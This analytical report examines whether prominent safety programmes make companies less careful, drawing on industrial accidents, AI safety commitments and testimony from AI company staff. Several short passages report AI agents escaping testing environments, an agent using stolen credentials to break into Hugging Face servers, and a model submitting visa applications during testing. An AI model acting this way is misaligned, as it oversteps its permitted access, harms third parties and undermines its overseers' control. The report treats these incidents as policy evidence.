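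Fifteen AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023, and Apple joined them in 2024. The commitments included testing their models for dangerous capabilities, reporting the risks publicly and protecting their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions. They looked for answers in what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company, agreed on about three quarters of the answers, and settled the rest with the other team members.

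Scores averaged 52% and ranged from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI. Companies did worst on the security of model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero. Only Google and Inflection received credit for empowering their trust and safety teams. That credit required evidence that a team existed and had adequate resources or authority.

These scores measure disclosure, so low scores don't prove that companies are free-riding. Only one of the eight commitments was about public reporting, so a company could have kept the others without publishing anything. A company also has a good reason to keep the details of its security secret, because publishing them might help thieves. High scores don't prove care either, because Wang and colleagues gave credit for a helpful step even if the company was also doing something that worked against the commitment.

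A broken promise also would not show that a company had become less careful. The study scored each company once and did not estimate what the company would have done if it had never signed. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report about six months after making such commitments, partly to clarify what they changed as a result. These reports would let readers roughly compare C(1) with C(0), although companies would be tempted to exaggerate the difference.

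The scores show little sign of adverse selection. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 39%. Membership itself helped some companies earn a point, but one point is worth only about three percentage points. A more important problem is that large developers have more staff to write safety documents, so the gap may reflect how much they publish. The scores cannot show whether the forum's members are also more careful.

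### The accord of September 2026

The White House accord followed a series of AI security incidents, above all a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI now faces a lawsuit over the hack, but Duball describes it in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* as the event that started the latest push for safety across the industry. As after Bhopal, trouble at one company also affected its rivals.

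Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, signed the accord. Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). Meta's chief executive reportedly wrote the text. The accord provides for internal controls, an independent auditor to assess whether they work, and a committee of each company's board to examine the auditor's reports, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). It also leaves open the possibility that these steps will become law.

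In December the companies agreed to dates, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out:

| By the end of | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
| December 2026 | Engage an auditor from outside the company |
| December 2026 | Announce a plan, with dates, for technical safety controls |
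| January 2027 | Adopt its own minimum standards for these controls |
| January 2027 | Try to convene an independent committee of its board to check compliance |

The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Duball reports that the White House announced no means of enforcement, although President Trump called the accord "morally binding".

Most of the deadlines, like the chemical codes, concern organisational structures. A company can form a team and hire an auditor on time without testing any model more thoroughly. The early years of Responsible Care suggest that the companies will meet the deadlines, advertise that they did, and improve no faster than they would have otherwise. The board committees may not help either, since the bank studies found that banks required to create risk committees did not become measurably safer.

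The companies could even become less careful if the accord reduces outside pressure. Duball calls it a stopgap for federal legislation, which Trump opposes. If members of Congress and journalists treat the accord as a substitute for a law, it will protect its signatories as Responsible Care seems to have protected chemical companies. Microsoft and Amazon might then face more scrutiny than before because they stayed out.

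The external auditors are the best reason to expect more from the accord than from early Responsible Care, which had no external auditors for its first 15 years. They are supposed to assess whether controls work, which is more demanding than certifying that a management system exists. But each company sets its own minimum standards, so an auditor might find that weak controls work as the company intended.

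Trump told reporters that the six companies that signed a voluntary accord on AI standards are "going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Companies can police each other, as nuclear operators have through INPO, and a group of six is small enough for each member to watch the others closely. But AI companies compete much harder than nuclear operators did. A developer that delays a launch may lose customers, and one that criticises a rival's testing may seem self-interested.

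The government's AI task force could play the part that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission played for INPO. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force's first action followed an incident in which an Anthropic model under test submitted visa applications. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force has also told developers to report incidents. To have influence like the commission's, it would need the power to stop a company from doing something profitable, such as releasing a model.

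### State laws that add penalties and audits

A company can leave a voluntary programme to avoid a penalty, but three American states have passed laws that cover the largest developers whether or not they have joined one. This removes adverse selection, because a careless company can't opt out of the law.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, protects whistleblowers, and provides for fines. Its closest counterpart in the chemical industry is the Toxics Release Inventory, which gave outsiders facts about every factory. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders", and the California law helps create them. But developers write their own frameworks, just as chemical companies set their own targets, so a developer that fears a fine for breaking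 its framework can promise less in the next version.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The fine for a first violation is up to $1 million, at most 0.2% of such a company's annual revenue, and will deter few companies by itself. The publicity may be a stronger deterrent, especially if customers or courts treat the violation as evidence of carelessness.

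Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits from 2028. This arrangement most resembles Responsible Care after 2005, and evidence from the chemical industry suggests a modest improvement that may take several years to appear. The effect should be larger if auditors examine how a company tested and released its models than if they only confirm that it has the right procedures on paper.

Incident reports could eventually give researchers data for comparing AI companies, like the data King and Lenox had on chemical plants. The reports will be hard to interpret in the first few years, because the companies that search most thoroughly for incidents will probably report the most.

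## Accident investigations at companies with prominent safety programmes

Data on banks and on the chemical industry's joint programme can show that conduct changed, but rarely what the people involved were thinking. After a serious accident, investigators can read managers' emails and ask staff why they made particular decisions. Their reports may therefore show that someone took less care because they thought a safety programme was controlling the danger. However, these reports cover only organisations that had serious accidents.

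A safety programme can fail to prevent an accident because it is too weak or targets the wrong danger. In either case, people might have been just as careless without it. An accident is evidence that visible safety investment makes companies less careful only if someone took less care because of the programme.

### Personal and process safety

Industrial companies distinguish personal safety from process safety. The following table is based mainly on a comparison in *Macondo Investigation Report Volume 3* (2016) by the Chemical Safety Board, the US agency that investigates chemical accidents.

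| | Personal safety | Process safety |
|---|---|---|
| Typical event | A fall, a dropped object | A gas leak, a fire, an explosion |
| Frequency and harm | Common, and usually hurts one worker | Rare, but can kill many people, including neighbours |
| Common measures | Injury rate, days off work | Leaks, inspections, unresolved audit findings |

Gloves and careful habits prevent many injuries but do not keep a corroded pipe from failing. Donald Winter, who led an inquiry into the Deepwater Horizon accident, told Insurance Journal (2012) that making sure workers wear the right boots has little to do with the safety of the whole system.

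Injury rates are popular partly because they are easy to use. A large plant has some injuries every year, so managers can track the rate and tie bonuses to it. The same plant may go decades without an explosion, so a count of explosions gives no warning of the first one. AI companies have a similar problem. A developer can count how often its chatbot gives dangerous answers, but a steady fall in that number is weak evidence about whether a model will one day sabotage the company's own systems.

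### Texas City

On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's refinery in Texas City restarted a unit after maintenance. They pumped flammable liquid into a tower for over three hours without draining any, and could not tell how full it was because instruments were faulty. The liquid overflowed, shot out of a vent stack and caught fire. The explosions killed 15 people in and around nearby office trailers and injured 180, according to the Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007).

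The refinery had a large and visible safety programme. In 2004 it trained nearly all its employees to watch how people worked, and they reported 48,000 observations. Injury rates fell, but leaks and other releases of material rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004, and three workers died in 2004.

In 2003 and 2004, safety determined 10% of the refinery's bonus and costs determined 50%. The only safety measure was the official injury rate, which leaves out deaths, and bonuses went up despite the three deaths. In 2003, the refinery stopped counting overdue process safety work in its bonus formula. The share of process safety work that staff finished on time fell from 95% in 2002 to 79% in 2004, and the refinery's process safety manager linked the fall to the change in the formula. Holmström's theory of employees with several tasks would predict this fall, so moral licensing isn't needed to explain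 it.

At the Chemical Safety Board's urging, BP asked a panel led by former Secretary of State James Baker to examine safety at its five American refineries. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), or Baker Panel, concluded that BP had mistaken falling injury rates for a sign that its processes were safe, which gave it a "false sense of confidence". The panel was instructed not to look for the causes of the explosion, so its conclusion describes how BP managed safety in general.

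The clearest sign of reduced care comes from a BP vice-president responsible for health and safety in refining. According to the Chemical Safety Board, this executive said that BP's leaders had considered intervening further at Texas City but had not, because injury rates had improved. If so, success in reducing injuries led them to take less care over another kind of safety.

This looks more like a mistake about risk than a feeling of having earned some leeway. In the earlier worked example, a developer launched too fast because it overrated its safeguard, and BP's leaders may similarly have overrated the refinery's safety. But in February 2005, refinery managers told two senior executives about the refinery's poor condition, inadequate training and unfinished process safety work. A year earlier, BP's own engineers had published an article warning that time off work was a poor guide to process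 safety. Leaders who still found the injury rate reassuring after these warnings may have judged the refinery generously because of its good record, an effect similar to moral credentials. They may also have wanted to save money. In late 2004 they asked for a 25% budget cut, and the refinery's manager got less than half of it reversed.

People at the refinery were not complacent. Consultants who surveyed 1,080 employees found exceptional fear of a catastrophe. The refinery's safety plan for 2005 warned that someone would probably be killed there within 12 to 18 months.

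The consultants also described a kind of moral hazard. Managers changed so often that one who put off maintenance could expect the consequences to come on "someone else's watch", while injuries counted against the current manager. This hazard came from rapid turnover, though, and would have existed without a safety programme.

A shortage of money also explains much of what went wrong at the refinery. Maintenance spending fell by 41% in the 1990s, mostly under the previous owner, Amoco. The Baker Panel could not determine whether BP had ever deliberately withheld safety funding to save money, but found that it had not always provided enough.

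### Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010, oil and gas burst from BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico and set fire to Transocean's drilling rig, the Deepwater Horizon, killing eleven people. Executives were visiting the rig at the time, partly to celebrate its low injury rate. Regulators had also given both companies prizes for their safety programmes over the years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *BP, Transocean faulted over preventive efforts in gulf spill* (2012).

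Neither company paid similar attention to "kicks", unplanned flows of oil or gas into a well that can lead to a blowout. BP's safety figures for the Gulf in 2009 covered injuries, days off work and oil spills, but not kicks. The entries for overdue inspections and assessments of major risks were blank.

On 8 March 2010, oil and gas flowed up the Macondo well for 33 minutes before anyone noticed. BP's engineers studied the geology, but the Chemical Safety Board found that neither BP nor Transocean, the rig's owner, investigated why the crew took so long to notice. The BP manager in charge of the well team didn't know that he had to report such an event. The failure to investigate was serious, but the rig's good injury record doesn't seem to have caused it.

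Transocean's main safety programme may have taken attention away from the safety of the well. Everyone on its rigs had to fill in a card each day about safe or unsafe behaviour they had seen, and had 15 minutes a shift to do it. A crew of 100 would spend 25 working hours a day on these cards. Workers said that the daily quota produced needless observations that diluted real concerns, and that safety meetings dealt with the number of cards rather than their content.

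Transocean celebrated safety figures that its president, Steven Newman, already doubted. In September 2009 he told senior managers that the company's supposed early-warning measures were all just counts of incidents and had nothing to do with preventing accidents.

Transocean's safety bonuses, which later caused an outcry, are weaker evidence than they seem, because the company awarded them after the accident and they can't have made anyone careless beforehand. *Bonuses come first at Transocean* (Barr, 2011) reported that the company told shareholders 2010 had been its best year ever for safety performance. But the company had also cut the safety part of the bonus from 115% of the target to 67.4% because of the deaths. A year earlier, it had withheld all executive bonuses after four deaths, according to the National Wildlife Federation's *Gulf Spill Rig Owner*. The bonus formula is more revealing,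 because it counted injuries, the potential severity of incidents and dropped objects, and did not mention major hazards such as blowouts.

PBS's *Deepwater Horizon Oil Report Fingers BP's Safety Lapses* reports that a federal investigation found an "overall complacency" aboard the Deepwater Horizon that may have contributed to the disaster. *Changing Business as Usual*, by the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, describes a survey of Transocean's staff from a few weeks before the blowout. The survey's reviewers thought front-line crews probably believed they knew all the hazards when they did not. Repeated praise under a safety programme might cause such overconfidence, but years of drilling without a disaster might equally explain it. On the Deepwater Horizon, 46% of respondents said some of their colleagues feared reprisals for reporting unsafe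 situations, a fear that can keep even worried people silent.

A comparison with Europe also counts against moral licensing. From 2004 to 2009, offshore oil and gas workers died more than four times as often per hour worked in American waters as in European ones, although many of the same companies operate in both. The Los Angeles Times reported that BP and Transocean used a more comprehensive approach to safety in countries that required it, such as Norway and Britain. If pride in a company's safety record had made its managers careless, it should have done so on European rigs too, so differences in regulation are a simpler explanation.

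BP's history includes another possible case of licensing. After Texas City, the company spent heavily on process safety in its refineries. An independent expert found that the refineries had met virtually all their milestones for 2009, though much work remained. The blowout followed within months, in BP's drilling business. The investigators' accounts point to a failure to share lessons between businesses, though BP's leaders may have felt that they had dealt with process safety. BP left safety largely to its separate businesses, and it had already failed to apply lessons from accidents at its Grangemouth refinery in Scotland to Texas City. The refinery programme does not seem to have made drilling more dangerous, but it didn't make it much safer either. The lack of much improvement is also evidence against moral consistency, which should have carried good habits from refining to drilling.

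### Columbia

A piece of foam damaged the space shuttle Columbia's wing during launch, and the shuttle broke up on re-entry in February 2003, killing seven astronauts. NASA officials told the Columbia Accident Investigation Board that any employee could stop an operation at the first hint of a problem, but the board found that this was not true in practice. Budget cuts had left a "silent safety" system without enough money, staff, independence or authority.

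Most of this is crowding out, because the safety organisation had lost the means to do its work. But a lack of money does not explain why safety staff also frequently accepted critical risks without any supporting analysis, even when they had the tools to do that analysis.

People raised serious concerns about Columbia's condition within a day of launch, according to AIChE's *Self evaluation tool*, but NASA failed to act on them. Managers may have taken the safety staff's silence as a sign that all was well. If so, the safety organisation would have been worse than none, because without it managers would have had to ask engineers directly. To show that it had made managers less careful, investigators would need evidence that managers dismissed the concerns because they trusted the safety organisation.

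The board also compared the loss of the shuttle Columbia with that of Challenger in 1986. In a passage quoted in the Center for Public Integrity's *NASA's failure to ensure safety in human space flight*, it found that a silent safety programme, schedule pressure and too little concern about unexpected problems had all returned. NASA had continued to describe itself as a cautious organisation after cuts had weakened it. Similarly, an AI company could leave the safety framework on its website unchanged while the team responsible for it shrinks.

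### Companies that had no accident

The Chemical Safety Board lists several other accidents that followed good injury records. An explosion at the Tesoro refinery in Washington State killed seven workers in 2010, a few weeks after the refinery had won a national safety award. Such cases show that a low injury rate does not prevent explosions, but not that it makes them more likely, because the list leaves out refineries with good injury rates that never exploded. Similarly, Enron and Volkswagen don't show that good works cause scandals.

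Investigators also know the outcome. A warning that seems obvious after an explosion may have been one of hundreds that managers received that year. Witnesses also have reasons to shade their accounts. It is less damaging for a vice-president to say that the injury rate misled BP's leaders than to say that they wanted to save money. Investigations of incidents at AI companies will have the same weaknesses.

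The Baker Panel examined four refineries besides Texas City, which partly avoided the problem of studying only failures. It found apparent complacency about serious process risks at all five, so complacency alone can't explain why only Texas City exploded. The panel also found a very open and trusting atmosphere at one refinery, Cherry Point, and a poor one at three others, including Texas City. All five had the same owner and much the same emphasis on injury rates, so local management seems to have mattered a great deal.

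### The Navy's submarines

The US Navy's SUBSAFE programme is the best-known case of a prominent safety programme that appears to have worked. From 1915 to 1963, the Navy lost a submarine about every three years to causes other than combat. In 1963 the nuclear submarine Thresher sank during a deep test dive, killing 129 people. The National Commission reports that the Navy set up SUBSAFE within 54 days and has not lost a submarine certified under the programme since.

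SUBSAFE is meant to keep water out of the hull and to make sure that a crew can recover if water gets in. It divides authority among three groups. Programme managers are responsible for a submarine's cost, schedule and quality, but can choose only from designs a separate technical authority has approved. A third group runs the certification and enforces the rules. The Navy also tries to cultivate what its officers call "chronic uneasiness", a habit of checking things even when they seem fine. This habit guards against the false confidence that the Baker Panel found at BP.

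At the old rate, the Navy would have lost about 16 submarines between 1963 and 2010. Luck can't explain a change that large, but better technology and the shock of losing the Thresher might explain some of it. The record also leaves out any submarines that the Navy lost before certifying them.

SUBSAFE covers only part of what can go wrong on a submarine, so its record is also evidence about the risks it doesn't cover. If the programme had made the Navy much more careless about fires or collisions, for example, a certified submarine would probably have sunk by now. Less serious accidents could still have become more common, so the record rules out only a large offsetting increase in other risks.

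ExxonMobil's safety system is a less convincing success. The company introduced it in 1992, after the Exxon Valdez oil spill, and later reported no spills from its ships between 2006 and 2009. But it also cited record-low rates of injuries that kept people off work, the kind of figure that had misled BP.

The Navy had advantages that AI companies lack. It faced no commercial competition, and its own crews would die if a submarine's hull failed. An AI company could still copy the Navy's division of authority. An executive who wanted to cut a model's testing from six weeks to two would then have to choose from test plans that an independent technical group had already approved.

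## What current and former staff of AI companies report

Without an accident investigation, outsiders learn about an AI company mostly from what its staff choose to say in public, and many of those who speak have just resigned.

Some current and former staff say that their company denied safety work the people or computing power it needed, which is an example of crowding out. Others say that managers overruled safety staff, which suggests that the safety team lacked authority. Either complaint can be true even if the safety team made nobody less careful. Staff testimony is relevant to moral licensing or moral hazard only if staff allege that a company used its safety work to reassure people, or that colleagues became less careful because a safety team existed.

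### OpenAI in 2024

Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever led OpenAI's superalignment team, which worked to prevent long-term disasters from advanced AI. Both left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team and spread its work across the company. Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) reported that Leike then wrote that OpenAI should spend much more of its "bandwidth" on security, monitoring and other preparations for its next models. He also accused OpenAI of neglecting "safety culture and processes" in favour of "shiny products", according to Fortune (2024).

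Jan Leike, who helped lead a well-known safety team at OpenAI, thought the company was investing too little in the team's work. His complaint was mainly about safety work being crowded out. Product staff may also have left safety culture to his team, but Leike himself pointed to a long disagreement with OpenAI's leaders over the company's priorities.

*Sam and Greg's response to OpenAI Safety researcher claims* reproduces a post in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the company had "a lot more to do". Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also wrote that they did not yet know when their next models would meet the company's safety bar, and that they would accept release delays if necessary. OpenAI then set up a Safety and Security Committee of directors, including Altman, and gave it 90 days to review the company's safeguards.

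William Saunders, who spent three years on OpenAI's alignment and superalignment teams, felt that people in power ignored proposals for improving how the company made decisions. According to Saunders, the first draft of the Preparedness Framework did not say whether OpenAI would release a model it knew had reached the Critical risk level. When staff discussed the draft, a senior executive asked, in effect, whether Saunders couldn't imagine wanting to release such a model. Saunders was also uneasy that the chief executive could override the Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI later removed the head of its Preparedness team in unclear circumstances, and Saunders thought this had probably reduced the team's capacity and influence.

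One of Saunders's general principles comes closer to moral licensing. Saunders thinks that people who have worked hard to build something and make it safe can't be trusted to think critically about its dangers, because it is hard to hold both thoughts at once. This resembles a moral credential, since the effort spent on safety changes how people see the remaining risk. But Saunders was writing about people who had done the work themselves, not colleagues who relied on them, and gave no example of a decision that went wrong for this reason. People who are proud of a product could also overlook its dangers even if nobody had done safety work on it.

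Helen Toner, one of the directors who removed Altman for a few days in November 2023, described something more like false reassurance. She said on the podcast *The TED AI Show* in May 2024 that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes, so directors could hardly judge how well those processes worked. OpenAI's chairman, Bret Taylor, replied that an outside review had found that the board did not remove Altman over concerns about product safety.

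Other former staff gave different reasons for leaving. Daniel Kokotajlo resigned in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly as it approached artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most things a person can. Miles Brundage left later that year and said one reason was the limits on what he could publish.

Eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind also published an open letter in 2024. They said that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns outside their companies, according to South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* observed that the group accused OpenAI of recklessness but offered few details. Those details are too sparse to show whether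 the alleged recklessness had anything to do with the company's safety work.

### Departures since 2025

In 2025 a group of former OpenAI employees submitted a legal brief opposing the company's plan to end its nonprofit's control over it. According to Fortune, the group included Kokotajlo and Steven Adler, and the brief accused OpenAI of betraying the mission that had attracted them. The brief's complaint was about who controls the company, not how carefully its staff test models.

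The number of departures alone would be a poor measure of discontent, because not every departure is a protest on the scale of Leike's. Carlini (2025), for example, announced in *Career Update* a move from Google DeepMind to Anthropic to continue research on adversarial machine learning, the study of how attackers can fool AI systems.

In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, Alex Turner describes leaving Google DeepMind after trying to stop Google from signing a military contract that he considered unethical. He sent Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, 25 pages of contract terms and oversight measures. According to Stan (2026), in *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’*, Turner told the New York City Council in October 2026 that Google signed the deal while senior policy staff were still reviewing these terms and measures.

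Turner, writing as TurnTrout, also accuses Hassabis of offering false reassurance. He points out that Hassabis says the company's principles have not changed, although Hassabis co-wrote the post that removed the ban on weapons from Google's AI Principles. If Turner is right, a published commitment continued to reassure people after the company had dropped part of it. But that part concerned military uses, and Turner doesn't say that the commitment made anyone at Google less careful about testing models.

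Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 attracted far more attention, although insiders had given similar warnings before (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*). Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. He thought both companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, but he did not call it fake (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). He believed researchers see the dangers clearly and carry on because they think a competitor would move faster if they stopped.

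This points to competition, not moral credentials, as the cause of the haste.

Coxon also testified to the New York City Council that AI now writes most of the code at these companies and that staff no longer check it very carefully. This is the most specific report of declining care in any of these statements, and it comes from someone who did not work on a safety team and could watch other researchers. But Coxon blamed the decline on a startup mindset. Staff might also check less because there is too much code to read, because the code has become more reliable, or because they trust a monitor to catch what they miss. Only the last reason would be risk compensation caused by a safeguard.

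Kokotajlo, who now runs the AI Futures Project, told the same hearing that companies are bad at spotting misaligned AI and getting worse, and that their safety fixes might turn out to be "duct tape that will fall off later". A company that mistook such fixes for lasting ones could launch too early, like the developer in the earlier example that overrated its safeguard. Kokotajlo did not say, however, that managers had relaxed because of the fixes.

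### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on safety. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate an incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face's servers. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently.

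OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). The company also told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it did not disclose the specific reasons (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

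Korbak, Wang and Balesni replied in an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, including the Safety and Security Committee. They deny dealing with outsiders beyond what their jobs required, and deny leaking information to the news site The Information about a supposed new model design that would be harder to monitor. They say the site's article undermined their work on limiting such designs.

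Each of them gave a separate account as well:

- Korbak says OpenAI told him, in person and not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job.
- Wang says the reason OpenAI gave her was that she had accessed an executive's email. She had received access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she says, she told the executive within minutes.
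- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models monitorable. He says he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing documents. He believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

Both sides may be partly right. A company may enforce a genuine confidentiality rule more strictly against people whose work has become inconvenient. According to the letter, OpenAI was still developing its policies during the Hugging Face investigation, so the two sides could honestly disagree about what those policies allowed. OpenAI may have legal reasons for not publishing details about former employees, but without those details its account is hard to check.

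The effect of the dismissals on the remaining staff matters more to the claim about safety investment than who was right. Korbak and colleagues write that people at OpenAI used to raise concerns and disagree openly, and that the dismissals have made them afraid to. If so, OpenAI still has a visible safety team, but one less willing to object. Managers might then take the team's silence as approval, as NASA's managers may have done before the loss of Columbia. However, the three had already left OpenAI when they wrote this, so they were reporting other people's fear.

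OpenAI's later conduct may be a better guide. In September 2026, Altman promised to give independent evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. The researchers fear that the company will use their dismissal as a reason to limit that access. Keeping the promise would count against that fear, whatever the truth about the emails and documents.

### Counting the allegations

The table sorts twelve statements by what they allege, and a statement can fall under more than one heading. The October 2026 letter and its authors' accompanying posts count as one statement, under "overruled", because dismissing safety staff for putting safety first would be a way of overruling them.

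| Statement | Starved of resources | Overruled | Used for reassurance | Colleagues relaxed | Other main complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leike, 2024 | Yes | – | – | – | – |
| Saunders, 2024 | Yes | Yes | – | – | – |
| Toner, 2024 | – | – | Yes | – | – |
| Kokotajlo, 2024 and 2026 | – | – | – | – | Irresponsible leadership, unreliable safety fixes |
| Brundage, 2024 | – | – | – | – | Limits on publishing |
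| Open letter, 2024 | – | – | – | – | Contracts that silence critics |
| Former OpenAI staff, including Adler, 2025 | – | – | – | – | Abandoning the nonprofit mission |
| Turner, 2026 | – | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| Pacing the Frontier letter, 2026 | – | – | – | – | Need for help to control the pace |
| Coxon, 2026 | – | – | – | – | Racing, careless checks of AI-written code |
| Hubinger, 2026 | – | – | – | – | No plan yet for superintelligence |
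| Korbak and colleagues, 2026 | – | Yes | – | – | – |
| **Total** | **2** | **3** | **2** | **0** | |

Only two of the seven allegations under the four headings are relevant to the claim, and both support it only weakly. Toner and Turner each describe a leader giving false reassurance, but neither describes anyone taking less care because of it. Nobody in the table alleges that colleagues became less careful because a safety team existed.

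Some of these classifications are debatable. Counting Saunders's principle about people who make things safe would put one entry in the "relaxed" column. Leaving out Turner's complaint, which concerns weapons rather than safety testing, would remove one from "reassurance". With both changes, two of the seven allegations would still support the claim. The testimony fits crowding out, weak authority and competition better than licensing.

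### Racing to beat someone worse

Several of these people describe an argument that could still connect safety investment with haste. Saunders defines a race as a company doing something it would otherwise consider harmful, because it thinks the world will be better off if it wins than if a rival does. Coxon gives a similar account of researchers who continue because a competitor would move faster.

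A company with a respected safety team can present its speed as a contribution to safety, while one that did no safety work would struggle to explain why the world should want it to win. Staff at the first company might then approve a rushed launch without feeling careless, because the team's work serves as a moral credential.

Neither Saunders nor Coxon makes this connection, and a company with a poor safety record may race just as hard for profit. But outsiders can check how a company acts on the argument. Saunders thinks a company that uses this argument to justify racing should write down when it would stop, regularly check how close its rivals really are, and try seriously to negotiate. Saunders saw no serious effort at OpenAI to do these things, apart from one attempt at an alternative to racing that went nowhere. OpenAI had also promised that if a safety-minded project came close to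 AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it, but Saunders considered that mostly unrealistic. A company that uses its safety record to justify speed and takes none of these steps deserves more suspicion than one that takes them.

### Staff who stayed

Some current staff share many of the leavers' worries. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied to Coxon that he was right. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10%. He believes Anthropic is trying its best, but says it has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and is not clearly on track to have one. *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reports that two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with Coxon.

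Such candour is some evidence against complacency. If Anthropic's safety work had falsely reassured its staff, the head of alignment science would be unlikely to announce that the main problem remains unsolved. But safety researchers think about these dangers every day, and the safety team's existence may reassure a product manager more than it reassures them.

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the American government, in a letter titled Pacing the Frontier, to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI development. Korbak and colleagues counted 394 OpenAI employees among the signatories. The letter supports the view that competition drives much of the haste, since employees who thought their own company could safely slow down alone would have had less need to ask a government for help. It also shows that some employees who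 have not resigned are concerned.

A petition counts only those who agree with it, so it can't show what most employees think. An anonymous survey, like the one of Transocean's staff before the Deepwater Horizon blowout, would also reach people who believe safety reviews work well or who are afraid to sign anything. To be useful here, the survey would have to include questions for product teams about how they test their work when they know a safety team will review it later.

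Some testimony suggests that safety staff do influence their companies. Saunders and several colleagues argued for limits on releasing High and Critical models. OpenAI adopted the limits, and Saunders gives the company credit for them. Here staff changed the rules for launches, though they did not stop a particular launch. Korbak and colleagues, who have little reason to flatter OpenAI, call its work with outside auditors in 2026 one of their proudest achievements. They also say that Balesni discussed the commitments on monitoring with directors and senior executives, and understood that senior people supported the work.

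Company representatives have mostly replied in general terms. At the New York hearing, Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI said that companies should not train models unless they can make an extremely strong case that people can keep them under control. Logan Graham of Anthropic said that his company welcomes "smart regulation" (Izaguirre, 2026, *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council*). Representatives of Google and Meta also testified, but SpaceXAI did not attend despite a subpoena. In these replies, the representatives did not discuss whether product teams rely too heavily on safety teams, though their critics had not accused them of that.

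After OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in the summer of 2026 that their models had broken out of testing environments, both said they were pausing some evaluations while they added monitoring and other protections. This added caution fits neither complacency nor moral consistency particularly well, because an embarrassing incident gives any company a reason to be careful for a while.

### Who speaks and what they saw

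People who resign in protest are not a random sample of staff. Employees who think the safety team works well have little reason to post about it, and reporters have little reason to quote them, so the testimony probably makes these companies look worse than a full survey would. This bias should make every kind of allegation more common, so it does not explain why so few allegations bear on the claim.

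Contracts have biased the record in the other direction. Saunders says OpenAI gave departing employees agreements under which they could lose vested equity worth millions of dollars if they criticised the company. It kept the agreements secret from current staff and began to withdraw them only after they became public. Kokotajlo refused to sign, giving up equity worth 85% of his family's net worth. A critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *What could be more topical on the EAF*, alleges that Anthropic also put concealed non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements and backed down only after the criticism of OpenAI.

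California's SB 53 has since given whistleblowers some legal protection. The New York City Council is considering a proposal to give them part of any fine that an AI company pays for breaking the law. That would encourage more people to come forward, but companies would then question their motives. Coxon has largely avoided that problem. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he left Anthropic two months before any of his equity was due to vest, so he had nothing to gain from the company's valuation.

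The people in the table may have reported honestly and still missed the behaviour in question. Most of them worked on safety or governance. If product managers became less careful because of them, it happened in meetings the safety and governance staff did not attend, and the managers may not have noticed it themselves. Safety researchers might also be reluctant to conclude that their work had made their colleagues careless.

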